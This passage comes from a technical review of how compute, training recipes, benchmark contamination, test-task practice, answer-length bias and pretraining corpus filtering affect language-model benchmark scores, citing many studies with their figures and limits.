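Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves hold over time by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods, from mid-2024 or earlier to early 2025, and comparing the curve from each period with the models of the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest MATH problems, more new models than intended scored above the curve, and the same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval in the earliest comparison. Results were similar for models released after the leaderboard closed, with the main exceptions again in mathematics.

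A 2-point error could mean that 4% of models beat the curve instead of the intended 2%, which is twice as many. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid missed the intended share by 2.2 points on later models, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. Compute clearly helps to predict the best scores, but part of the apparent stability arises because the curve is set at a level that few models reach in any period.

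The advance in mathematics looks largest when size is measured in parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimated the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures do not hold compute fixed, because developers can now train a model of a given size on many more tokens. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. More tokens may explain much of the rise on MMLU-Pro, where the score attainable with a given amount of compute was stable. In mathematics that score also rose, so better training recipes probably contributed, and training on material that resembles the tests may have too.

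Base models fall far below the curve on MATH and IFEval, but only slightly below it on MMLU-Pro. The wide gap on the first two benchmarks is a best case for post-training, because the curve follows the most successful of many attempts. The leaderboard includes 633 models derived from Llama 3 8B alone. A developer who post-trains a base model once should expect a smaller gain than the gap suggests.

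The curves are also limited evidence about the effect of compute, because most of the models are derived from a few base families, chiefly Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, and only a few bases were trained with any given amount of compute. If the bases trained with more compute also had better data, the curve would reflect both. Zhang and colleagues say that their method "does not claim compute is the only driver", and that a new kind of recipe could raise the whole curve.

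### Typical models and the best models

Liu and colleagues emphasize the recipe and Zhang and colleagues emphasize compute, but their findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. Suppose that 100 models with the same compute score anywhere from 30 to 55 on a test. Liu and colleagues try to predict each model's score, so they have to explain the 25-point spread, which compute can't explain because it is the same for every model. Zhang and colleagues estimate only the top of that range, near 55, which doesn't change when a poor recipe puts a model below it.

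Compute predicts the best scores well if, at each level of compute, some developer has already found a good training recipe. The height of the curve of best scores against compute therefore depends on those recipes. When most developers improve their recipes together, as seems to have happened in mathematics, the best scores rise at the same level of compute.

Both patterns appear in a single dataset that Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, assembled from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They converted MMLU-Pro scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers after an adjustment for guessing. They then fitted

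log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The period effect represents improvements that all developers share, and the developer effect represents a company's own data and methods. The remainder includes whatever is specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to attribute 32% of the variation in scores to compute, 14% to the developer and about 7% to the release period. The remaining 47% includes differences in fine-tuning and specialization, but also measurement error. Among major developers' models alone, compute's share was 45%. The training recipe thus matters a great deal across the whole range of models, but the regression does not identify which parts of it matter.

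For the best models, by contrast, the regression attributes more than the whole improvement to compute. The adjusted score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B, the top scorer of the first period, to 85% for GPT-4.5, the top scorer of the last, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. The regression attributes +2.9 to compute, which grew about 5,000-fold, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the particular models.

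But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's size or token count, so Mertens and colleagues had to use an outside estimate. If that estimate is too high, the regression would overstate compute's contribution and leave a negative remainder, and the remainder is in fact negative. When they repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from this source, compute was still the largest factor in the growth of the best scores. They also left out reasoning models, so their results do not cover the gains from long reinforcement learning runs.

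For models below the frontier, the recipe made much more difference. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% was Google's Flan-UL2. By the end of the period it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute the saving about equally to shared progress and the developer's own methods. But part of the saving appears only because the compute figure leaves out the training of a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down that model and retraining the result on the original's outputs.

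They also found large differences between models from the same company. After adjusting for compute and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile performed as well as one at the 10th percentile with 41 times the compute. Such multiples look large because scores rise slowly with compute. With a slope of 0.79, 41 times the compute raises a score from about 30% to 60%.

### Efficiency of model families

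Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced a method that includes the effect of the training recipe in its description of each model family. They analyzed the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and found that three combined scores captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80%. The second emphasized mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming.

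Within a family, each combined score S rose steadily with the logarithm of compute:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

The slope θ and the starting level ν differ between families, and together they measure how efficiently a family's recipe turns compute into ability. For the first combined score, this line accounted for over 90% of the variation within each family. So compute can predict scores much better among models with the same recipe than among models with different ones.

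Ruan and colleagues used the combined scores to predict performance on harder tasks, including arithmetic and agent tasks. In May 2024 they published some of their prediction formulas, which accurately predicted the performance of later models, including Llama 3.1 405B. But predicting one test score from others does not require knowing why a model family is efficient, so the method cannot separate the effects of good data from those of good architecture.

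Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main combined score in Ruan and colleagues' method is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the method treats every quirk of a benchmark as real ability. The paper proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several underlying abilities, and each benchmark measures those abilities with some error. This model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than Ruan and colleagues' method did.

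Other successors have estimated how separate skills depend on scale. *Sloth* (2024) introduced scaling laws based on skills that all model families share. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) fitted a related statistical model to 285 language models from 170 families. It treats each skill as depending on parameters, training tokens and a term for the family. Mathematics depended more on tokens (coefficient 0.77) than on parameters (0.43), while everyday reasoning, as measured by HellaSwag, depended more on parameters (0.84) than on tokens (0.38). Instruction-following depended only weakly on tokens (0.32) and parameters (0.19). Cai and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which they consider the main source of the skill.

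Cai and colleagues treated base and fine-tuned versions as separate families, so they could also compare the two at the same scale. The chat versions of Yi-1.5, a model family from the Chinese company 01.AI, were clearly better than the base versions at following instructions and differed little in other skills. *Sloth* had found that instruction-tuned models were worse at reasoning, whereas Cai and colleagues saw a possible slight benefit to mathematics. Neither result shows which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, because the family term combines the data mixture with every later training step. They list both among the variables that future versions should include.

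## Tests of whether higher benchmark scores mean greater capability

The comparisons so far treat a higher benchmark score as a sign of greater capability, but a training change can also raise a score by giving the model practice at the type of task in the test, exposing it to the test questions, or teaching it the expected answer format. When a judge picks the better of two answers, a model can also score higher just by giving longer answers. Researchers have measured all of these effects, and some are as large as the gains that developers report for better training.

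### Practice at the test task

Test-task training means training on data that resembles a benchmark's task, without necessarily containing its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured its effect on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, because developers began to report such practices around then. For example, the developers of Qwen included instruction data in pretraining, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose data mixtures by testing them on benchmarks. The older group included Pythia and Llama 2, and the newer group included Qwen 1.5, Gemma and Llama 3 8B.

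To compare the groups at equal compute, they fitted

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the point on the log-compute scale where scores begin to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead.

They then gave every model the same practice before testing it again. For multiple-choice tests, the practice data was about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For mathematics, it was about 600,000 problems from two public datasets. They also ran the fine-tuned models on five harder benchmarks, without adapting the practice data to them. The last column gives the size of the remaining gap, whichever group was ahead:

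| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice (points) | Gap after practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, the older models gained far more from the practice than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead almost disappeared. The same happened on MMLU with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, while on GSM8K the lead shrank from 15.4 points to 2.7.

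The gaps that remained on MMLU-Pro and the hardest MATH problems were statistically significant. Poorly matched practice may explain part of them, and the rest could be real improvement. MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer choices, while most of the practice questions had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro to four choices, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

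Leaked questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead on multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability, without showing it a list of options, and newer models had no significant lead on these versions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by about 11 points on HellaSwag and 12 on ARC. If they had memorized the questions, they would probably have led on both versions. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut their lead to less than a point. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but showed no sign of greater knowledge.

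### Whether practice counts as capability

Developers can object that a model that solves more word problems after training on word problems has gained an ability people want. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree. They say that training on the test task "is not a malpractice" and compare it to runners' altitude training, which the organizers of the 1968 Mexico City Olympics did not ban. But they are concerned that comparisons are misleading when some models have trained on the test task much more than others.

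The objection is stronger for GSM8K than for MMLU, because arithmetic in several steps is useful outside tests and picking a letter from a list rarely is. The 600,000 practice problems may have taught the older models mathematics that the newer ones had already learned in pretraining. If so, the newer models' original lead reflected a real difference in mathematical ability, and the practice let the older models catch up. The GSM8K estimate is also imprecise. A second version of the analysis put the remaining lead at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a lead of about 6 points is possible.

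One way to judge practice on a benchmark is to check whether it improves scores on other tests of the same ability. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on reworded versions of half the questions in a benchmark. On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the reworded half and the half left out of training. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it rose by 7 points on the half left out. Scores on related benchmarks generally did not improve.

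This suggests that a model can learn a benchmark's style of problem without getting better at the wider skill. The evidence is weakest for MuSR. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the related test, TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to reveal a modest gain.

### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions, or close variants of them, were in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on corpora containing 0 to 3,162 exact copies of the MATH test set. Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to near the maximum. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized solutions without learning the mathematics. But the largest model had only 344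 million parameters, and larger models memorize more easily.

Rewording tasks does not always remove the advantage of having seen their answers. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no clue to which was right. Singh trained two versions of each model on the answers to different halves of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from a guessing level of about 25%, and by almost as much when Singh reworded the tasks. These models were larger, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, and had to remember one fact per task instead of a long solution. Training presented each fact 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats, and the size of the effect depends on this setup.

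For released models, the most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers usually look for matching strings, such as the 13-word overlaps that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which misses reworded questions. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for items equivalent to test questions. They found at least one for every MBPP programming task and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The developers have since corrected this.

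Equivalents of benchmark questions make up only about 4 in 10,000 items in the whole corpus, but even that share can affect scores. When Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with the same share of reworded MuSR questions, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no MuSR equivalents in Olmo 3's real data, so the experiment does not show that Olmo 3's published MuSR score was inflated.

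When the training data is secret, investigators have to look for traces in the model's behavior. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares how predictable the model finds the suspect texts with how predictable it finds similar texts that it has never seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference makes the same kind of comparison but uses another model to write the unseen texts.
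- CoDeC places other items from the dataset before each test item. If they often make the model less confident about the item, it has probably trained on the data.

Only 201 of 335 contamination checks gave the right result. On Pythia models, whose training data is public, the first method was right in 28 of 32 checks, the second in 12 and the third, CoDeC, in 16. CoDeC got that score by flagging everything, including texts that the models had never seen. The first method did well because the researchers had truly unseen texts of the same kind, which investigators of a commercial model rarely have. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the training data is clean. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a statement about the method and the available access, not as proof.

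Another approach uses the date when a test became public. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly competition, and its 2025 questions could have leaked only into models released after early February 2025. Zhang and colleagues predicted each model's AIME-2025 score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of problems, and tested whether later models did better than predicted:

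logit(AIME) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after the contest, otherwise 0)

The logit of a score is its log-odds, and γ measures any unexplained advantage of the later models. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIME-2025 scores show no clear sign of inflation, but that modest contamination remains possible. Even a significant γ would not have proved contamination, because later models may have been trained more on competition problems. And if later models' MATH-500 scores were inflated too, the comparison could miss contamination in AIME-2025.

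### Answer format

A grader counts a response with no usable answer as wrong, regardless of the model's knowledge. When Ye and colleagues left the closing word "Answer" out of the prompt, davinci often gave such responses. Suppose a base model gives usable answers to 40% of questions and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 28%. If instruction tuning makes every answer usable and accuracy stays at 70%, the score rises by 42 points with no new knowledge.

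On tasks that involved identifying names or parts of speech, davinci gave far more usable answers when the prompt included three examples. The examples did not significantly improve its performance on inference tasks, so format was probably not the main obstacle there. Ye and colleagues also tried three differently worded prompts per task, and every model's scores depended on the wording, including those of the instruction-tuned models.

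Grading software can reject correct answers too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program, the LM Evaluation Harness, gave MATH's reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They helped its developers fix the error in August 2025, but some MATH scores from before then may be wrong. A model that wrote its answers in a form the program accepted would have looked better at mathematics.

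### Judged win rates

Open-ended requests have no single right answer, so some benchmarks ask a judge to choose the better of two models' responses. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with baseline responses that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. The score is the model's win rate.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much the AlpacaEval win rate depends on the length of a model's answers. The baseline model wins 50% of the time against itself by definition. Asking the same model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

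Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. They fit

P(win) = σ(model + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction)

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier for the best scores at a given compute. The model term represents the difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline. The difference in length is d, and s is its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off, so beyond a certain point extra length adds little. The corrected win rate comes from setting d to zero.

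With the correction for answer length, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the model ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places, so some of their apparent gains from RLHF were probably due to longer answers.

People's votes depend on style as well. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added response length and formatting, such as headers and lists, to the statistical model behind the Arena's ranking. Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. A later version also adjusts for emoji and sentiment, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

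These corrections can remove real differences in quality. A longer answer sometimes wins because it explains its reasoning or covers more of the question, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate this from a preference for length. A win rate can also match human votes closely without measuring knowledge. Feuer and colleagues (2025) report in *Style Outweighs Substance* that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with direct measures of knowledge, safety or instruction-following.

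### Checking a claimed gain

Four checks help to tell whether a higher score reflects greater capability:

- Give all the models the same practice at the task before comparing them. This is expensive: for their 56 base models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 GPU hours for the practice and 400 for the tests.
- Use test questions written after the models' training ended. This rules out leaked questions, but not differences in practice.
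- Give base models several solved examples in the prompt, so that they do not lose points only because they don't know the answer format.
- Repeat the test with several prompts, and check that the gain is larger than the variation between them.

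## Pretraining experiments that change the text corpus

Even when a gain in capability is real, researchers cannot tell from the gain alone which part of a model's training produced it. To isolate the effect of the text, they pretrain several models from scratch on different corpora, keeping the architecture, number of tokens and training settings the same, and then give every model the same tests.

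Experiments that filter the corpus usually keep the number of training tokens fixed, even when the filter discards most of the pages, so they measure the effect of better pages but not the effect of having fewer of them.

*Dolma* (2024), which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, describes a typical setup. Its developers used models with 1.2 billion parameters and stopped each run at 150 billion tokens, because it was not feasible to do a complete run for every decision about the data.

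### Removing sources and changing the age of the text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. In one set of runs, they removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile, a public corpus with 22 sources. They then fine-tuned every model on the same question-answering data and tested it on 27 other sets of questions. Because the fine-tuning was the same for every model, familiarity with the task should explain little of the difference between them.

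The table compares each model with one trained on the whole Pile. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and OpenWeb consists of pages that Reddit users linked to.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Average change in score | Change on questions from the same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8% | −6.2% |
| Books | 7% | −2.7% | +1.0% |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.4% | −4.1% |
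| Biomedical papers | 15% | −1.2% | −5.8% |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6% | no such questions |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3% | −1.3% |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1% | no such questions |
| Other academic papers | 13% | +0.2% | +2.2% |
| Social media | 1% | +0.4% | no such questions |

Removing Common Crawl hurt performance the most, even on academic questions, where scores fell by 5.9%. Removing academic papers did not lower those scores. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books already cover most academic topics. But Common Crawl is also the largest source, and books mattered more relative to their size.

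The smaller differences are unreliable because each corpus had only one training run. Removing social media, about 1% of the text, lowered scores on web questions by 3.7% and on common-sense questions by 3.5%. Such a small change is unlikely to have had effects that large, so chance may account for differences of several percent in any one category.

Longpre and colleagues also pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested them on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test, even after fine-tuning on data from the same year as the test. They fell faster when the test was newer than the text, but models pretrained on newer text also did worse on old tests. Comparisons between models released years apart therefore depend partly on the age of the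 test.

### Filtering for quality and toxicity

Longpre and colleagues tested quality filtering on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages from 2019. They scored each page by how much it resembled Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, with a classifier that Google had used for PaLM. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the data raised the average question-answering score by 2.5%. Removing the lowest-scoring 54% raised it by only 0.7%, and removing the highest-scoring 27% lowered it by 3.1%.

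The classifier's quality ratings did not predict which scores would improve. Scores on academic and biomedical questions rose by about 6% with the lightest filter, although the classifier rates such text poorly. Scores on questions about books fell by 2.2% with the lightest filter and 6.7% with the strictest, even though books were among the classifier's examples of good text.

Removing the most toxic 39% of C4 made models less likely to produce toxic text but worse at recognizing it, and lowered their average question-answering score by 2.7%. Some of that drop may come from training on less data. Quality filtering, by contrast, made models better at recognizing toxic text and more likely to produce it. Filtering for either quality or toxicity can evidently change the other, partly because the two can overlap unexpectedly, as in the Pile, where books scored high on both.

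### Classifiers trained on explanations and educational text

Later filters are much stricter and choose their examples of good text differently. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a testbed for comparing filters, with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed training recipes for models with 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and 53 tests. One of its main measures, CORE, averages scores on 22 of the tests, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

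Their best filter is fastText, a simple classifier that scores a page using its words and word pairs. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a set of instructions with answers and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages. They then kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good examples.

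With 1.4-billion-parameter models, this filter raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2. Asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it only to 28.6, and keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how many other pages link to them, lowered it to 26.1. The choice of examples of good text mattered more. At 6.9 billion parameters, CORE was 41.0 with the instructions and Reddit explanations, 35.7 with Wikipedia, and 37.5 with a mixture like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.

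Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used Llama 3 70B Instruct to rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge. They trained a small model to predict these ratings, applied it to the 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb corpus, and kept the pages with a predicted rating of at least 3. The resulting corpus, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

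Models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC's school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for models trained on FineWeb. All the models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 350 billion tokens. Rules had already removed spam and badly formatted pages from FineWeb, so these gains are in addition to any from ordinary cleaning.

Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu and compared it with one trained on their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline. The table also includes their longer run and several models from other developers. The last column shows the average over all 53 tests, on the same scale as CORE.

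| Model or corpus | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | All 53 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 37.3 | 24.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 50.8 | 31.8 |
| DCLM-Baseline with added code and mathematics | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 63.7 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.8 | 34.1 |
| MAP-Neo | 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 57.1 | 40.4 |
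| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 66.2 | 46.3 |

Only the first two rows form a controlled comparison. The longer run nearly matched Llama 3 8B with less than a sixth of the compute. This suggests that the corpus was very good, but the two models' training methods also differ. Li and colleagues also found their model weaker than its rivals at code and mathematics.

The 13.5-point gap on MMLU between the first two rows may exaggerate the difference in knowledge. After 140 billion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 26.3, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, while the DCLM-Baseline model scored 38.3. Penedo and colleagues report 33.6 for a much smaller model after only 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. The two groups probably tested MMLU in different formats, and some of the gap could reflect how early a model learns to answer questions in the format that Li and colleagues used.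 Test format is a weaker explanation for the gap on the 53-test average, which covers many kinds of task.

Newer open corpora have not removed the advantage of models trained on far more text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, trained on 6 trillion tokens, with Qwen 3 8B, trained on 36 trillion. Qwen leads by 52.0 to 40.1 on MATH and by 71.2 to 49.0 on HumanEval. Because Qwen's corpus is secret, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of more data from the effect of better data.

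### When removing or adding text backfires

Removing the many duplicate pages in web archives usually improves the models trained on them. But when Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots at once, which deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, scores hardly improved. For one snapshot from 2013, they trained one model on the text they had kept and another on the text they had removed, after removing duplicates within the latter. The model trained on the removed text was better. The kept text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, so uniqueness was a poor sign of quality. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately worked much better.

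Adding reputable sources can also lower a model's scores. Li and colleagues replaced a third of several web corpora with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and posts from question-and-answer sites. This raised the CORE score by 2.2 points for C4 but lowered it by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline. Longpre and colleagues had recommended including as many sources as possible, but their web text was less strictly filtered. The value of a source therefore depends on the text it replaces, so a gain measured with one corpus may not carry over to a better one.

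### Why a filter helps one test and hurts another

When the number of tokens is fixed, training on more of the pages a filter favors means training on fewer of the others. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education, history and culture than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it predict Wikipedia, academic papers and code better, but Reddit posts and ordinary web pages worse. This mix suits MMLU and ARC, which test school and university subjects, more than HellaSwag, where completing everyday passages depends on knowing how ordinary events unfold.

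The average scores are consistent with such a trade-off. Across Penedo and colleagues' eight tests, FineWeb-Edu's average gain over FineWeb was only about 2 points. The gains on MMLU and ARC alone would account for nearly all of that, so scores on the other six tests together must have changed little. Penedo and colleagues chose the minimum rating of 3 as a compromise between performance on knowledge tests and performance on tests like HellaSwag.

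Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what such classifiers select. A classifier learns to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages. If it does so perfectly, and has seen equal numbers of each, the score of a page x is

s(x) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

Here p_ref is the page's probability under the reference set and p_web is its probability under the web corpus. A page that is four times as probable under the reference set as under the web corpus scores 0.8. A second page might be more typical of the reference set, but if it is equally probable under both, it scores only 0.5. The filter therefore gives higher scores to text that is unlike ordinary web pages, even over text that is more typical of the reference set.

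Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by training 350-million-parameter models on text filtered with increasing strictness. With most reference sets, stricter filtering kept improving accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. But loss on the reference set itself fell at first and then rose. With two of the reference sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The filters seem to help mainly by removing noise, including text that resembles the noisier parts of the reference set.

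Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the scores measure quality in general. If one text is cleaner than another, a model trained on it may do better even on messy text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They observed this when they deliberately corrupted documents, but not when they compared pages with high and low classifier scores. They conclude that the scores mostly reflect style and subject. "High quality" in these experiments therefore means useful for a particular set of tests.

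The choice of reference set therefore matters. The best ARC-Easy scores came from using ARC-Easy questions as the reference set, which means choosing pretraining text that resembles the test. FineWeb-Edu is a milder case, since its raters looked for school-level knowledge and its largest reported gain was on school science. That gain may reflect real knowledge, but it probably overstates the improvement on tasks unlike school tests. Li and colleagues checked DCLM-Baseline for leaked questions by removing text that matched MMLU and HellaSwag items, and neither score fell, so exact copies probably don't explain the scores. The check does not rule out the effect of reworded questions or training on similar tasks.

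Reordering training text can improve a model in one area and worsen it in another, even when no text is removed. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a 7-billion-parameter model, sorted general documents from simple to complex vocabulary and mixed in code and mathematics separately. In a trial, loss on mathematics fell from 0.97 to 0.94 bits per byte of text, but loss on general tests rose by 0.03 to 0.09.

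### Whether small runs predict large ones

Developers usually choose a corpus for a large model by comparing small models trained on each candidate. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds and 100 training tokens per parameter. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that did better with small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, using the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

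Predictions from 150-million-parameter models were right for about 80% of the 300 pairs, so a developer would choose wrongly about 60 times, compared with 150 for a coin toss. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

How reliably small models ranked corpora varied greatly by test. Very small models were enough for ARC-Easy, but HellaSwag required much larger ones, and rankings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, were almost unpredictable. Small models solve almost no programming tasks, so Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the models gave to the correct program. This measure correctly predicted about 80% of the comparisons between corpora on HumanEval and MBPP, but it did not improve predictions for mathematics.

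Some wrong predictions probably involve corpora that are nearly equal. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some corpora, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between two single runs could easily be chance. This is a problem for many of the results above, since Longpre and colleagues ran each corpus once and Li and colleagues could not study variation between runs thoroughly. Penedo and colleagues averaged two runs in their filtering trials, and their 11-point gain on ARC is too large for noise of this size to explain.

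Other studies found closer agreement between small and large models. Across ten ways of preparing data, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between results at 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and 0.98 between 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. In *Olmix*'s tests of data mixtures for Olmo 3 (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, while models with 1 million were unreliable. But a high correlation across very different corpora does not mean that results from small models can identify the better of two good ones. None of these checks used models with more than 7 billion parameters.

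### Whether better text changes the slope of scaling

A better corpus might lower the loss by a similar proportion at every scale, or its advantage might grow or shrink as training gets longer. In the loss law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the first case would change the coefficients A and B, and the second would change the exponents α and β. Suppose the last term is 400/D^0.28 for one corpus and 800/D^0.31 for another, with everything else equal. The second corpus is better only beyond about 11 billion tokens, so a developer who tested both on 5 billion tokens would choose the wrong one for a long run.

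In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on QualityPajama, a collection of 23 versions of Common Crawl. Fourteen versions came from filtering and removing duplicates, and nine included pages that a language model had rewritten. When the researchers fitted the loss law separately for each version, both the exponents and the coefficients differed between versions, and the fitted curves often crossed. This contradicts the conjecture in *Neural Scaling Universality* that details of the data change only the coefficients.

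The number of models makes the evidence for the filtered versions look stronger than it is. For the version with exact duplicates removed, the fitted E is 0.05, which would mean that a perfect predictor gives the actual next token a probability of about 95% on average. That is implausible for ordinary text. Versions with a higher exponent also tended to have a higher coefficient, as happens when the data are not enough to estimate the two separately. The ranking of filters by exponent also changed considerably with the text used to measure the loss.

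The fits for rewritten text seem more reliable. In the comparison of ordinary pages with pages rewritten as questions and answers, E stays between 1.41 and 1.53, but α still differs, at 0.38 for the ordinary pages and 0.47 for the rewritten ones. So changing the text can probably change the slope, but the size of filtering's effect on it is uncertain.

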